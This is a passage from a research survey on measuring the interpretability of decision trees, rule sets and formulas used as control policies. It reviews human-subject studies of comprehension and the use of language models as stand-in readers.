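Formulas need their own measures because they have no paths. The simplest is length, the total number of variables, constants and operations. The genetic-programming study of policies described earlier gave variables, constants and operations different weights, chosen by hand. In *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues instead estimated the weights from people's answers.

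Researchers generated 1,000 random formulas with up to four variables and put multiple-choice questions about them online. Each respondent answered eight questions, four on a formula's output and four on its behaviour over an interval, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The researchers recruited students and staff by email, and others through Reddit and Twitter. They received 334 responses, or 2,672 answers, in about 35 days.

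To get a score, Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features and multiplied each group's share of correct answers by its average confidence, rescaled to run from zero to one. After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers they had 73 data points, to which they fitted a linear model:

score (%) = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n − 3.4a − 4.5c

Here ℓ is the length, n the number of operations, a the number of non-arithmetic operations such as sines and square roots, and c the number of times one non-arithmetic operation acts directly on the result of another. The adjustable pump's formula, speed = 0.02 × (90 − level), has length 5 and two operations, both arithmetic, so its score is 77.1. Taking the square root of the whole expression lowers the score by 4.1 points, about as much as adding four or five constants, which lower it by 0.9 each. Nesting has the largest penalty, with a sine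 of a square root losing 4.5 points for the nesting alone.

The model's fit is moderate. When the researchers predicted each data point from the others, the model explained about half of the variation (R² = 0.545), with an average error of 26 per cent. The model also pools both kinds of question, so its score doesn't show whether a formula is hard to trace or hard to describe. The researchers had too few respondents to separate experts from beginners, and plant operators' answers might well produce different weights.

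Even so, when Virgolin and colleagues used each measure to guide genetic programming on 13 datasets, the fitted measure tended to produce longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic operations than plain length did. On most of the datasets, its most accurate formulas also had smaller errors on new data. The researchers considered these formulas at least as easy to interpret, but they did not test them with a new group of readers.

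### What size leaves out

Ringer and Tokic concede that a larger tree could be more readable than a smaller one if its attributes are clearly understandable. For example, a water operator can check a variable such as "pressure at the north gate" against a gauge, but can do very little with "component 3 of the compressed sensor data", even in a tree with three nodes.

Two rules in a rule set can apply to the same state and disagree, a problem that lists avoid. A set of 31 rules has 31 × 30/2 = 465 pairs that might conflict in this way. Of two sets of equal length, one may have no overlaps and the other hundreds. A reader who wants to describe the policy has to find all of them.

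A path is easier to follow when its tests repeat a variable than when each test uses a new one. A path that tests whether the level is below 80, then below 60, then at least 40 has three tests, but the reader only has to remember one interval, from 40 to 60. In the experiments on rule sets in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), repeated variables slowed people down much less than extra lines or new concepts did.

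Memory can make a policy harder to follow without making it larger. The village pump switches on and off too often near 40 per cent, and an engineer could fix this with a new tree that runs the pump below 40, stops it above 60, and otherwise leaves it as it was. This tree has five nodes, like the old one, but at 50 per cent the pump may be running or stopped, and the operator can't tell from the current reading which is right. The racing program's accelerator formula has a similar problem. If each past error counts as one variable, the formula has length 21 and ten operations, all arithmetic, and it gets a respectable 69.9 on the fitted measure. The survey had no formulas with memory, so that score leaves out the work of finding the earlier readings. Kohler and colleagues mention a related difficulty with programs that contain loops, where the written-out size of the policy changes from one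 step to the next if the number of repetitions depends on the state.

### Which measures people have tested

The best-supported measures of complexity are simple counts. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reports that Piltaver and colleagues found a clear relationship in 2016 between the complexity of decision trees and how well people understood them, though the link was weaker in parts of an earlier study. Experiments also support counting runtime operations and, for rule sets, lines and new concepts. For formulas, the evidence comes from a survey by Virgolin and colleagues.

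The support for average path length, visit-weighted paths and description length is mainly reasoning about what a reader has to do. Kohler and colleagues compared their measures with the conclusions of earlier user studies but recruited no readers of their own. Ringer and Tokic say that leaf count may not be a sufficient measure and that user studies are still needed. Nobody appears to have tested any of these measures with operators reading a policy for a plant they run.

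Another approach is to ask readers how hard they had to work to understand a policy. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Model Alignment*, showed ten participants explanations of policies for Atari games. The participants answered single-choice questions about each policy, then completed the NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire that covers factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. Wan and colleagues divided the percentage of correct answers by the effort score. Their own method, which produces behaviour trees that break a task into subgoals and back-up plans, scored 85 per cent for understanding and 40 for effort, a ratio of 2.13. Ordinary decision trees scored 70 and 50, a ratio of 1.40, and policies from a neural method scored 65 and 60, a ratio of 1.08.

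Effort is worth measuring, since an operator handling several alarms has little to spare. But the ratio of understanding to effort can mislead, because a policy that people understood only 40 per cent of the time with an effort score of 15 would get 2.67 and beat all of these. With ten participants, the five-point gap in understanding between decision trees and the neural method is too small to rely on. Wan and colleagues do not report how large the trees were, so we can't tell from the study how effort grows with size.

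### Language models as stand-in readers

Human studies are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a large language model instead of human readers. Bashir and colleagues made an early attempt with a score called LINT. One copy of GPT-4 reads a program and explains it in ordinary language, without technical terms or line-by-line instructions. A second copy tries to rebuild the program from the explanation alone, and a third checks that the explanation follows those restrictions. The score measures how similarly the original and rebuilt programs behave, taking the best of five attempts. LINT comes closest to the task of describing a whole policy.

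One test added lines that had no effect to 20 computer-written policies for MicroRTS, a simple strategy game, to make them harder to read. Programs rebuilt from explanations of these policies chose the same action as the originals 94.5 per cent of the time without padding, 86.6 per cent with 10 useless lines and 73.2 per cent with 23. A different policy picked at random from the same collection agreed with the original 73.3 per cent of the time, so with 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs matched the originals no better than a random pick did. The scores for ten human-written policies also fell, from 98 to 85 per cent.

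This shows that the score responds to deliberate clutter. We do not know whether it tracks human understanding, because Bashir and colleagues assumed that padded programs are less interpretable instead of asking people. They still regard user studies as the gold standard and warn that a language model may know either more or less about the subject than the intended reader. They compared behaviour only in states that came up in matches against ten opponents, so an explanation could omit a rare but dangerous case without lowering the score.

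Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-imodels*, went further and wrote 200 tests in which a language model is given only the printed text of a fitted model. Some tests involve tracing, which means working out the output for a given input. Others involve working out how the output changes with an input, or which input would produce a given output. The last task is close to reasoning backwards from an action in an incident. Of the 157 tests they held back from development, ordinary linear regression passed 69 per cent and a type of tree with eight leaves passed 66 per cent. In the user studies that Kohler and colleagues cite, however, people found trees easier than equations. The difference may be that arithmetic is easier for language models than for people. The comparison is loose, because Singh and colleagues intended their score for AI agents that analyse data, not for human readers,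 and their models predict numbers from tables instead of controlling anything.

More recent work suggests that a language model can pass such tests without using the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. The classifier was wrong on half of the test cases, so always giving the correct category would have scored 0.5. With only a description of the task and the category names, the language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, and explanations of the classifier usually added little. When the researchers replaced the category names with neutral labels, the best-scoring "explanation" was one that only revealed which name belonged to which label.

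A similar shortcut could affect tests on control policies. Without using the tree, a language model could answer that the village pump runs when the tank is nearly empty. It would probably guess that the pump stops when the tank is 97 per cent full and power is cheap, but the tree's output for that state is "run". Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases in which the classifier is wrong. The equivalent for a controller would be states in which the policy does something a sensible person would not expect.

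## How does human understanding change as trees and rule sets grow?

As a tree or rule set grows, people take longer to use it and find it harder to use. Whether they also make more mistakes depends on the task, the readers and the time available. The experiments behind these findings used small models. The largest tree whose number of leaves was reported had 11, while the trees described earlier for power grids, online video and data-centre traffic have between 100 and 2,000. The participants were students, researchers and paid online crowd workers, not operators.

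The models were also classifiers, which sort cases into categories instead of controlling a system. A tree that classifies an animal as a bird or a fish has the same form as one that runs or stops a pump, so findings about reading one should partly apply to the other. But these experiments can't show whether people would notice a fault that develops over many decisions, such as the pump's rapid switching.

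### Who read what

*What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) reports the most detailed experiment on trees. The researchers asked people online about trees that sort animals into seven classes by features such as feathers and number of legs. Of the 69 participants, 52 answered every question: 26 students, 19 researchers with doctorates in data mining and 7 other IT specialists. The 11 main trees had 3 to 11 leaves, and the longest path had seven tests.

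In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied how people use rule sets. Each set described either the meals an imaginary alien likes or the medicines that treat its symptoms, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants predicted the rule set's output, checked a suggested output, or judged whether changing one input would change whether a suggested output was correct. The researchers varied the number of lines (2, 5 or 10), the length of each line's output, the number of new concepts, and how often the relevant inputs reappeared. They recruited 900 crowd workers for six experiments but analysed data from only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions.

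For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) recruited 1,000 crowd workers and analysed the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had tried fully. Each person worked out the output of a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a yes or no) and a small neural network, then gave the new output after one input changed slightly. The researchers measured size by the runtime operation count described earlier. Their version counts each test in a tree as three operations, because the reader looks up a value, compares it with the threshold and checks whether the path has ended. The leaf adds two more, so a path of d tests takes 3d + 2 operations, or 17 for five tests and 32 for ten.

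*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared model formats as well as sizes. Business students with no experience of any of the formats worked with trees, if-then rules and decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with one outcome for each. They classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent.

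The table compares the largest models from these experiments with some of the controllers described earlier. Slack and colleagues did not count leaves, but one tree they show has a path of ten tests.

| Model | Purpose | Leaves or rules |
|---|---|---|
| Rule set, Lage and colleagues | Reading experiment | 10 |
| Tree, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) | Reading experiment | 11 |
| Tree, Van Puyvelde and colleagues | Heat pump | 32 |
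| Tree, Dmitruka and Freivalds | Power-grid switching | 100 |
| Tree, Meng and colleagues | Video quality | 200 |
| Two trees, Meng and colleagues | Data-centre traffic | 2,000 each |
| Tree, Bastani and colleagues | Half-cheetah robot | 4,879 |

The video tree has about 18 times as many leaves as the largest tree in the reading experiments, and each data-centre tree has about 180 times as many. Piltaver and colleagues limited the size of their trees to keep the text readable on screen. They didn't consider this a drawback because, in their view, people rarely use large trees in practice. That may be true of trees for sorting animals, but engineers who distil controllers regularly produce larger trees and offer them for inspection.

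### Larger models take longer

Size had its most consistent effect on response time. In the rule-set experiments, each extra line added 1.0 to 1.2 seconds to the average time for a correct answer, so going from 2 lines to 10 added about nine seconds. After a strict correction for the number of tests, the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings, which were meals and medicines, but the estimates for the two were very similar.

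At the same rate, a set of 200 rules would take over three minutes per question, more than the two minutes an operator might have during an alarm. This is a rough illustration, since 200 rules is twenty times the size of the largest set anyone read. Readers might learn to skip rules that obviously don't apply, or they might lose their place and start again.

Slack and colleagues also found that people took longer as the number of operations increased, most clearly when they worked out an output for the first time. People answered the second question, about a slightly changed input, much faster, which suggests that they checked only the part of the calculation that the change affected. An operator who has just traced one decision may likewise need little time to trace the next if the measurements have changed only slightly.

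In the animal experiment, the time people needed to classify an animal depended mainly on how deep in the tree the answer was. They took 17.8 seconds on average. A controller that acts once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, and checking them all at that speed would take about seven hours.

### Mistakes depend on the task and the reader

The four experiments had different results for accuracy. According to a summary in *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2014), the business students answered less accurately as the models grew. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy clearly declined for trees as the number of operations increased, but they found no clear trend for logistic regression or neural networks, which covered a narrower range of operation counts. Lage and colleagues found no significant effect of any kind of complexity on accuracy. People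 reading the animal trees tended to make more errors on deeper questions in every task except classification, but the increases were not statistically significant.

Part of the explanation is that people can trade time for accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they believe this is why complexity led to slower answers rather than wrong ones. In their pilot studies, people under time pressure preferred to guess rather than risk not answering. Operators cannot always take longer over a larger policy when several alarms are sounding, so complexity that slowed participants in an experiment could cause operators to make mistakes, although none of these studies measured that.

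Lage and colleagues excluded people who failed the practice questions, so the remaining participants could already handle logical rules. This removed more than half of their recruits, which they attribute to models and tasks designed with expert users in mind. Their results therefore show how size affects people who can already read a rule set, but provide little evidence of how many people can.

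Slack and colleagues kept a much broader group of participants, who did worse. Tracing a decision in a tree requires only comparing pairs of numbers, yet 213 of the 930 people (23 per cent) gave the wrong output. There were two possible answers, so if everyone who couldn't follow the tree guessed and half of them guessed right, only about 54 per cent followed it correctly (54 plus half of the other 46 is 77). 594 people (64 per cent) gave the right output for both the original and the changed input.

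Readers of the animal trees classified 97.6 per cent of cases correctly, but most were trained in computing, the trees were small, and the features were familiar. The crowd workers worked with unnamed variables and values such as a = −80, so some of their errors may have come from comparing negative numbers. An operator would know the measurements better than the crowd workers but would probably have less experience with decision trees than a data-mining researcher.

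Results varied more between tasks than between tree sizes. The table shows the results for each of the four tasks in the animal experiment, averaged over all the trees in that task.

| Task | What people had to do | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Find the class of one animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Explain | Say which features would have to change to put it in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
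| Validate | Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Discover | Find a property that is unusual for a class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

Classifying is the same as tracing a decision. The "discover" task is the closest to an open-ended search for faults, because the reader has to find something without knowing where it is. In one example, readers had to discover from the tree that being flightless is unusual for a bird. More than a quarter of the answers to the "discover" task were wrong, even though none of its four trees had more than 11 leaves.

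Training helped most with the harder tasks. The data-mining researchers classified 99 per cent of cases correctly, and the students did almost as well. The researchers scored 96 per cent on explaining and 89 per cent on discovering, while the students scored 83 and 64 per cent. An engineer's success at finding something odd in a small tree is therefore weak evidence that someone with basic training will find it too. Piltaver and colleagues similarly warn that surveys of students alone could be biased.

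Validating a statement was about as easy as classifying, whereas Huysmans and colleagues found that logical questions were considerably harder. Their students were new to all three formats, and some of their logical questions required comparing two whole models. Checking one statement usually means looking at only part of a tree, so both results may be right.

### Confidence and perceived difficulty

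The business students became less confident in their answers as models grew, and they could tell which questions were hard. That is somewhat reassuring, because an operator who knows they don't understand a policy may be more likely to ask for help than one who is confidently wrong.

Ratings of difficulty followed response time closely in the other experiments. Lage and colleagues used a five-point scale, on which each extra line raised perceived difficulty by 0.05 points and each new concept by about 0.2. Going from 2 lines to 10 thus added only 0.4 points. The researchers caution that crowd workers may have called slow questions difficult because taking longer lowered their hourly pay.

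People also rated whole trees without answering questions about them. When Piltaver and colleagues showed a tree with 4 leaves beside one with 10, more than 90 per cent of respondents found the smaller one easier to comprehend. Across 11 trees, the average difficulty rating correlated strongly with the number of leaves (0.97, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship), and less with the number of nodes (0.88) and depth (0.57). No tree's average rating reached "difficult to comprehend", so the ratings cover only the easy end of the scale.

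### New concepts cost more than extra lines

In the rule-set experiments, cognitive chunks slowed people more than the other types of complexity did. A cognitive chunk is a new concept that the reader has to hold in mind as one unit. For the village pump, an engineer might define "storm reserve" as "a wind warning is in force and power costs less than 10 cents", then write the rule "if storm reserve applies and the level is below 90, run the pump".

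Each added concept added about six seconds, as much as five or six extra lines. Going from one concept to five added over 20 seconds. Repeating a variable added at most two seconds each time, and the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. These effects ranked in the same order for meals and medicines and across the three tasks, so the ranking is more convincing than any single estimate.

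Lage and colleagues also compared giving a concept a name and a separate definition, as with "storm reserve", with writing out its conditions wherever a rule needed them. People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the concepts had names. In their technical report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), the researchers had predicted that names would save time by replacing long conditions. They suggest that separate definitions made the rule set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones.

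This result is a reason to avoid shortening a policy by inventing terms. Ten rules that mention "storm reserve" are shorter than ten that spell it out, but a newcomer has to find the definition, check both conditions and return to the rule. The result may not hold for an operator who uses the term every day and no longer looks it up. Participants saw each concept only briefly, and Lage and colleagues ask whether the effect would persist with familiar concepts or ones that a rule set uses many times.

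### Why depth and total size have different effects

Tracing a decision in a tree involves only one path, so Piltaver and colleagues recorded question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer a question. Question depth had the strongest effect of the tree-structure features they studied. In classification, a deeper answer significantly increased response time in 13 of 18 comparisons and perceived difficulty in 16 of 18. In the "explain" task, people had to click once for every level of the path, so some of the extra time came from using the mouse.

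The number of leaves mattered less for these questions and made no clear difference when the answer was near the top. It mattered more in the "discover" task, because finding an unusual property requires at least scanning the whole tree. It was also the main influence on people's opinions of whole trees. When two trees had nine leaves each but one was twice as deep, respondents on average saw almost no difference between them.

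Unlike a tree, a rule set has no branches to guide the reader, so someone who wants the output for one state has to check every rule to see which apply. Tracing a decision therefore takes longer as the rule set grows. A balanced tree with 200 leaves needs at most eight tests for a decision, but the same policy written as a rule set has 200 rules to check. A rule list is easier to trace because the reader can stop at the first match, but a rule set can be better for describing a policy. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec in which people described parts of a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from rule sets than from rule lists.

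The evidence on tracing comes much closer to the size of real controllers than the evidence on describing does. A balanced tree with 2,000 leaves has a depth of 11, only four tests more than the longest path in the animal experiment, and the power-grid tree has a depth of 18. Trained readers could probably trace both, slowly and with some errors. But to describe either tree, they would have to understand at least nine times as many leaves as anyone read in that experiment.

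Piltaver and colleagues proposed a measure that accounts for both depth and use. For each leaf, it adds up the number of branches at every node on the path, multiplies the total by the share of examples that reach the leaf, and sums the results. In a tree with two branches per node, this is twice the average path length that Wu and colleagues used. The measure's correlation with the difficulty ratings was 0.94, which lends some support to average path length as a measure. A simple count of leaves had a correlation of 0.97, but with only 11 trees, the difference is too small to show which measure is better.

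### When people prefer the longer model

Some researchers doubt that smaller models are always easier to understand. Freitas (2013), in *Comprehensible classification models*, argues against using size as the only criterion. Others have suggested that people distrust very simple explanations of complicated things. A doctor might reject a one-test tree for diagnosing heart disease, even though it is easy to read, because it omits nearly everything they consider relevant.

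In the experiment most often cited for this view, Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) asked 50 students to compare pairs of models from three tree-learning and three rule-learning algorithms. Later papers disagree about the result. Piltaver and colleagues (2016) report that understandability fell with complexity, while Lage and colleagues list the experiment among those in which larger models can be easier to interpret. The students gave opinions about the models but did not have to use them, so the study is weak evidence about what they understood.

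In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim define plausibility as how likely a user is to accept a model as an explanation for a prediction. They found no strong preference for short rules in about 3,000 judgements from crowd workers, and a weak preference for longer rules in some subject areas.

One possible reason they discuss is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. "The wind rises and the price falls" can't be more probable than "the price falls", because the second happens every time the first does. People may respond to rules in a similar way. "If the price is low, the wind is strong and demand is normal, run the pump" sounds more considered than "if the price is low, run the pump". The extra conditions make the rule apply less often,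 but they don't make it right when it does apply, since both versions can still run the pump when the tank is full.

Asking people which model they prefer is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they understand it. Their preferences can match their performance, as when people preferred the 4-leaf animal tree to the 10-leaf one, but can also reflect familiarity, trust or apparent thoroughness. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan in which very detailed explanations from medical software made people trust it more and rely on it too much. Article 14 of the EU AI Act warns about this kind of over-reliance by operators, which it calls automation bias.

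Longer explanations can also improve understanding when the extra text describes behaviour that the reader would otherwise miss. Lage and colleagues cite Kulesza and colleagues (2013), who found that more complete explanations helped people form an accurate picture of how recommendation software worked. The pump's one-sentence description would likewise be more useful if it added that nothing stops the pump when the tank is full.

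### Where the proposed limits come from

Researchers who set a numerical limit on policy size often rely on studies of short-term memory. The best-known limit comes from the psychologist George Miller, who argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in mind at once. An item can be a chunk of several smaller ones, so the nine letters CIAFBINSA become easy to remember once the reader sees them as the names of three American agencies. Some tree researchers limit each path to between five and nine conditions, which matches Miller's range of seven plus or minus two.

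Later work suggested a smaller number. *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (Cowan, 2001) put the limit at about four chunks when people can't rehearse the items or combine them into larger groups. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) tested how many variables people can relate to each other, which is closer to reading a policy. People interpreted graphs in which each variable's effect depended on the others. Their accuracy and speed fell noticeably between three and four variables, and with five they did no better than chance.

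None of these numbers can be used directly as a limit on nodes, because a reader doesn't have to remember a tree that is on a screen. To trace a decision, they need to know where they are in the tree and the value they are about to compare, and they can forget each test once they have passed it. This fits the animal experiment, where deeper paths made classification slower but not less accurate. The memory limits matter more when a reader has to combine tests, or when an operator must recall a tree they studied earlier during an alarm.

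Node count is a poor measure of how hard a tree is to understand, even when a reader has to describe the whole policy. A tree with 32 leaves, or 63 nodes, can represent a policy with five yes-or-no variables in which the effect of each depends on all the others. That is more interacting variables than people could handle in the experiment by Halford and colleagues. By contrast, the 999-node staircase described earlier approximates a single comparison, whether y is greater than x, so a reader who recognises the pattern can describe the entire tree in one sentence.

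A tree can also make interactions easier to understand by letting people consider one branch at a time. Halford and colleagues chose problems that were hard to break up this way, so their limit may be too strict for someone with time to work through a tree. It is more likely to apply to an operator who has to consider the level, price, wind, demand and reservoir together during an incident.

How a tree looks can matter as much as its size. Respondents in the animal experiment compared trees side by side on a scale from −3 to 3. Replacing a plain-text tree with a coloured diagram raised the average rating by 2.31 points, more than the 1.92-point advantage of a 4-leaf tree over a 10-leaf one. Replacing meaningless names with meaningful ones raised it by 1.54 points. In the validation task, negatively worded statements slowed people down more than any of the tested increases in tree size did.

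A good diagram helps only while the tree fits on the screen. If each leaf needs two centimetres for readable text, a tree with 11 leaves is 22 centimetres wide and one with 200 leaves is four metres wide. The reader then has to scroll, zoom or hide branches, and remember whatever is out of view. Memory limits therefore matter again for large trees, but the size at which this happens depends on the display and the reader's task.

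### The cognitive window

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2021) proposed a different kind of limit in *Beneficial and harmful explanatory machine learning*, based on how an explanation affects performance. They call a set of machine-learned rules beneficial if people who receive it do better at a task than people who learn the task alone, and harmful if they do worse.

The researchers call the conditions under which rules can help the cognitive window, which has two bounds. First, when a person is learning from an explanation, the range of possible rules they have to consider must be small enough for them to search. Second, applying the rules must take less mental effort than solving the problem with what the person already knows. A 40-condition rule for deciding whether to stop a pump that is filling a nearly full tank would fail the second bound, because an operator could more easily reason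 that the tank is about to overflow.

Ai and colleagues tested this by having people learn simple two-player games, some with machine-learned rules and some without. Compared with people who learned alone, those whose rules fell within the window did significantly better, and those whose rules fell outside it did significantly worse. An explanation that is too complex can therefore be worse than no explanation, a possibility the other experiments did not examine.

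These two bounds are the closest any of these researchers came to a definite upper limit, but they depend on the person as well as the rules and don't give a number of nodes. The second bound becomes stricter as the person gets better at the task. An experienced operator may have less use for a long rule than a beginner because they already have a quicker way to decide. The participants were learning to play a game themselves, whereas an operator auditing a controller has to understand what the controller will do, even when they would have chosen a different action.

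### A gradual decline, with no established threshold

None of the experiments on trees and rule sets found a size at which understanding suddenly failed. Response times rose gradually over the sizes tested, and accuracy either fell gradually or didn't clearly change. The methods would have made a threshold hard to detect. For example, Lage and colleagues fitted a linear model to results for rule sets of 2, 5 and 10 lines, which assumes each extra line has the same effect.

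Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle above about 100 operations, but they saw this only with their largest neural networks. They had no trees or logistic regressions of that size to compare, so they couldn't tell whether the problem was the number of operations or the networks themselves. For a tree, 100 operations would correspond to a path of about 33 tests. The longest path in the power-grid tree takes only 56 operations, but people's accuracy with trees was already falling on the much shorter paths they were given. The 100-operation figure also applies only to tracing one decision, not to describing a whole policy.

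In the animal experiment, accuracy stayed about constant for quick, easy questions and began to fall once a question took longer than about ten seconds. This drop was related more to the difficulty of the question than to the size of the tree. In a tree with 11 leaves, people reached the ten-second point when they had to search for an unusual property, while classifying an animal remained easy throughout.

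## Can people predict what a controller will do from its decision tree?

People can usually predict a controller's next action from its decision tree if the tree is small. In an experiment with policies for moving through a maze, participants were right 83 to 90 per cent of the time with trees of 4 to 10 leaves. Experiments on control policies resemble an operator's work more closely than experiments on classifiers do. However, most of the participants were crowd workers, and the power-grid tree described earlier has ten times as many leaves as the largest maze tree.

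### A tree, a rule list and a simplified network

*Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* reports an early test in which Silva, Killian and colleagues gave each of 15 participants three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants worked out the action in five states, then rated statements such as "The model is difficult to understand" on a seven-point scale.

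The researchers thought the original network would be too frustrating to work through by hand, so they removed its non-linear functions and restricted its weights to two possible values. Participants still took significantly longer with this simplified network than with the tree or the list, and rated it significantly less usable and interpretable. When they saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task.

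Silva and colleagues reported times and ratings, but not how many predictions were right. Their results show that people find a small tree quicker and more pleasant to use, but not that they use it correctly. The ratings are also a poor guide to how well a policy performs. Participants rated the rule list well above the network, yet rule lists of this kind averaged 414 points at the task, while the trees averaged 499.5 and the best policies scored 500.

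### The same driving policy as a tree, text or program

*Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024) reports a larger experiment, with 231 crowd workers. The policy, a full decision tree of depth three with 8 leaves and 15 nodes, drove a simulated car along a three-lane highway. It came from a collection of 200 policies that people had specified in earlier research, none of which was larger.

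Each participant saw the policy in one of four formats: a tree diagram, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified and indented version of that paragraph, or a short program made of if-else statements. All four contained the same information, so any difference in how well people predicted the car's behavior would come from the format.

Participants watched a one-minute video of the car, followed by four eight-second clips. After each clip they chose the car's next few actions from five options and rated their confidence. They then answered the same questions with the explanation in front of them. One possible answer was that the car would keep its speed and crash into the car ahead. Someone who ignored the policy and imagined a sensible driver would rule that out, so the test partly separates people who read the policy from people who guessed. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose driving because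 people already have expectations about it, which an explanation of a badly behaved car has to correct.

Their main score rewards people for being confident when they are right and penalises them for being confident when they are wrong:

score = Σ (confidence × result with the explanation) − Σ (confidence × result without it)

Each right answer counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, multiplied by the person's confidence, which runs from 0.2 to 1. The score is the total for the four questions answered with the explanation minus the total for the four answered without it. Suppose someone is moderately confident (0.6) throughout the first round and gets two answers right and two wrong, for a total of zero. With the explanation, they are very confident (0.8) throughout and get three right and one wrong, for a total of 0.8 × (3 − 1) = 1.6. Their score is 1.6 − 0 = 1.6, out of a possible 8. A measure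 like this suits operators because confident mistakes lower the total more than hesitant ones, and an operator who is confidently wrong about a controller may not step in when it misbehaves.

People with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than people with the original paragraph. These differences are adjusted for how well people had done without any explanation. On the weighted score, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people with the simplified text, and people with the program scored 1.4 points higher than people with the simplified text. Tambwekar and Gombolay report significant advantages for the tree over text, but not over the program.

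Participants rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program, although it helped them less. This conflict is limited, since they found the tree and both texts easier to use than the program, and no format significantly affected their trust. One likely reason for the conflict is that sentences are easy to read one at a time, but the reader has to find the one that applies, whereas following a tree's branches leads to the right one.

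The more computing experience participants had, the worse they did with the simplified text relative to the tree and the program, though only 46 of the 231 reported any. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. A plant that chose a format by asking operators which they liked could end up with one that makes the controller harder to predict. However, participants spent an average of only 18 minutes on the whole survey, and Tambwekar and Gombolay point out that preferences may change with practice.

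They also tested the effect of first impressions. In the opening video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy was driving in both cases. Those who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards the system but predicted its actions just as well. Operators may similarly become less enthusiastic about a controller's explanations after an accident but still understand them just as well.

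### Explaining a policy by how it differs from a familiar one

An operator who receives a new controller often knows the old one well, so an engineer could explain only the changes: "the same as the old controller, except that the pump also runs whenever power is cheap". Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, tested whether such contrastive explanations are easier to use than complete ones.

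Participants first memorised how a player called Alice moves through a maze of 20 by 20 squares. She moves up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays where she is if something blocks her. Participants then read trees for a different player and predicted that player's move from a marked square. Each tree was either complete, with a move at every leaf, or contrastive, with some leaves labelled only "same as Alice". The researchers generated the policies from random combinations of conditions instead of training them by reinforcement learning.

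This experiment varied the size of the policy. Small trees had a depth of three and 4 or 5 leaves, and large ones had a depth of five and 9 or 10 leaves. The researchers chose squares that needed paths close to the maximum depth, so that a large tree would also take longer to trace. The table gives the share of correct predictions, with two values in each cell because the researchers tested each size on two groups of policies. Random guessing would give 20 per cent.

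| Type of tree | 4 or 5 leaves | 9 or 10 leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 86% and 83% | 84% and 90% |
| Contrastive | 80% and 92% | 72% and 80% |

Doubling the number of leaves in a complete tree did not lead to more mistakes. It may have affected response time, but the result was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Size had a clear effect for contrastive trees.

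People answered faster with a complete tree than with a contrastive one when both were large, and when only the contrastive tree was large. Contrastive trees were never significantly better, even at half the size. Narayanan and colleagues suggest this is because keeping a second policy in mind takes effort. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since 98 per cent of participants correctly answered a question about Alice's policy halfway through. The disadvantage might disappear for operators who have worked with the old controller long enough that they no longer have to think about it.

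The high accuracy is partly due to the experiment's design. The researchers excluded 36 of 87 participants, mostly for failing practice questions twice, and kept the trees small enough to fit on a screen and not be too challenging. They expect people would find much larger trees very difficult to understand.

### Trees with formulas in their leaves

The ordinary trees in all of these experiments end in fixed actions. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) instead puts a linear controller, a weighted sum of measurements, in each leaf. For the adjustable village pump, one leaf containing speed = 0.02 × (90 − level) would replace the 50-leaf staircase described earlier. Across six control tasks, the paper's trees matched or outperformed the alternatives, by up to 33 per cent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters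 than neural networks.

Paleja and colleagues present a demonstration with 14 physical robot cars as evidence that their trees are interpretable and useful. A demonstration can show that a policy works outside a simulator, but not how accurately a newcomer could predict what the policy will do. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023) describes the same kind of tree as human-readable and says it permits formal verification.

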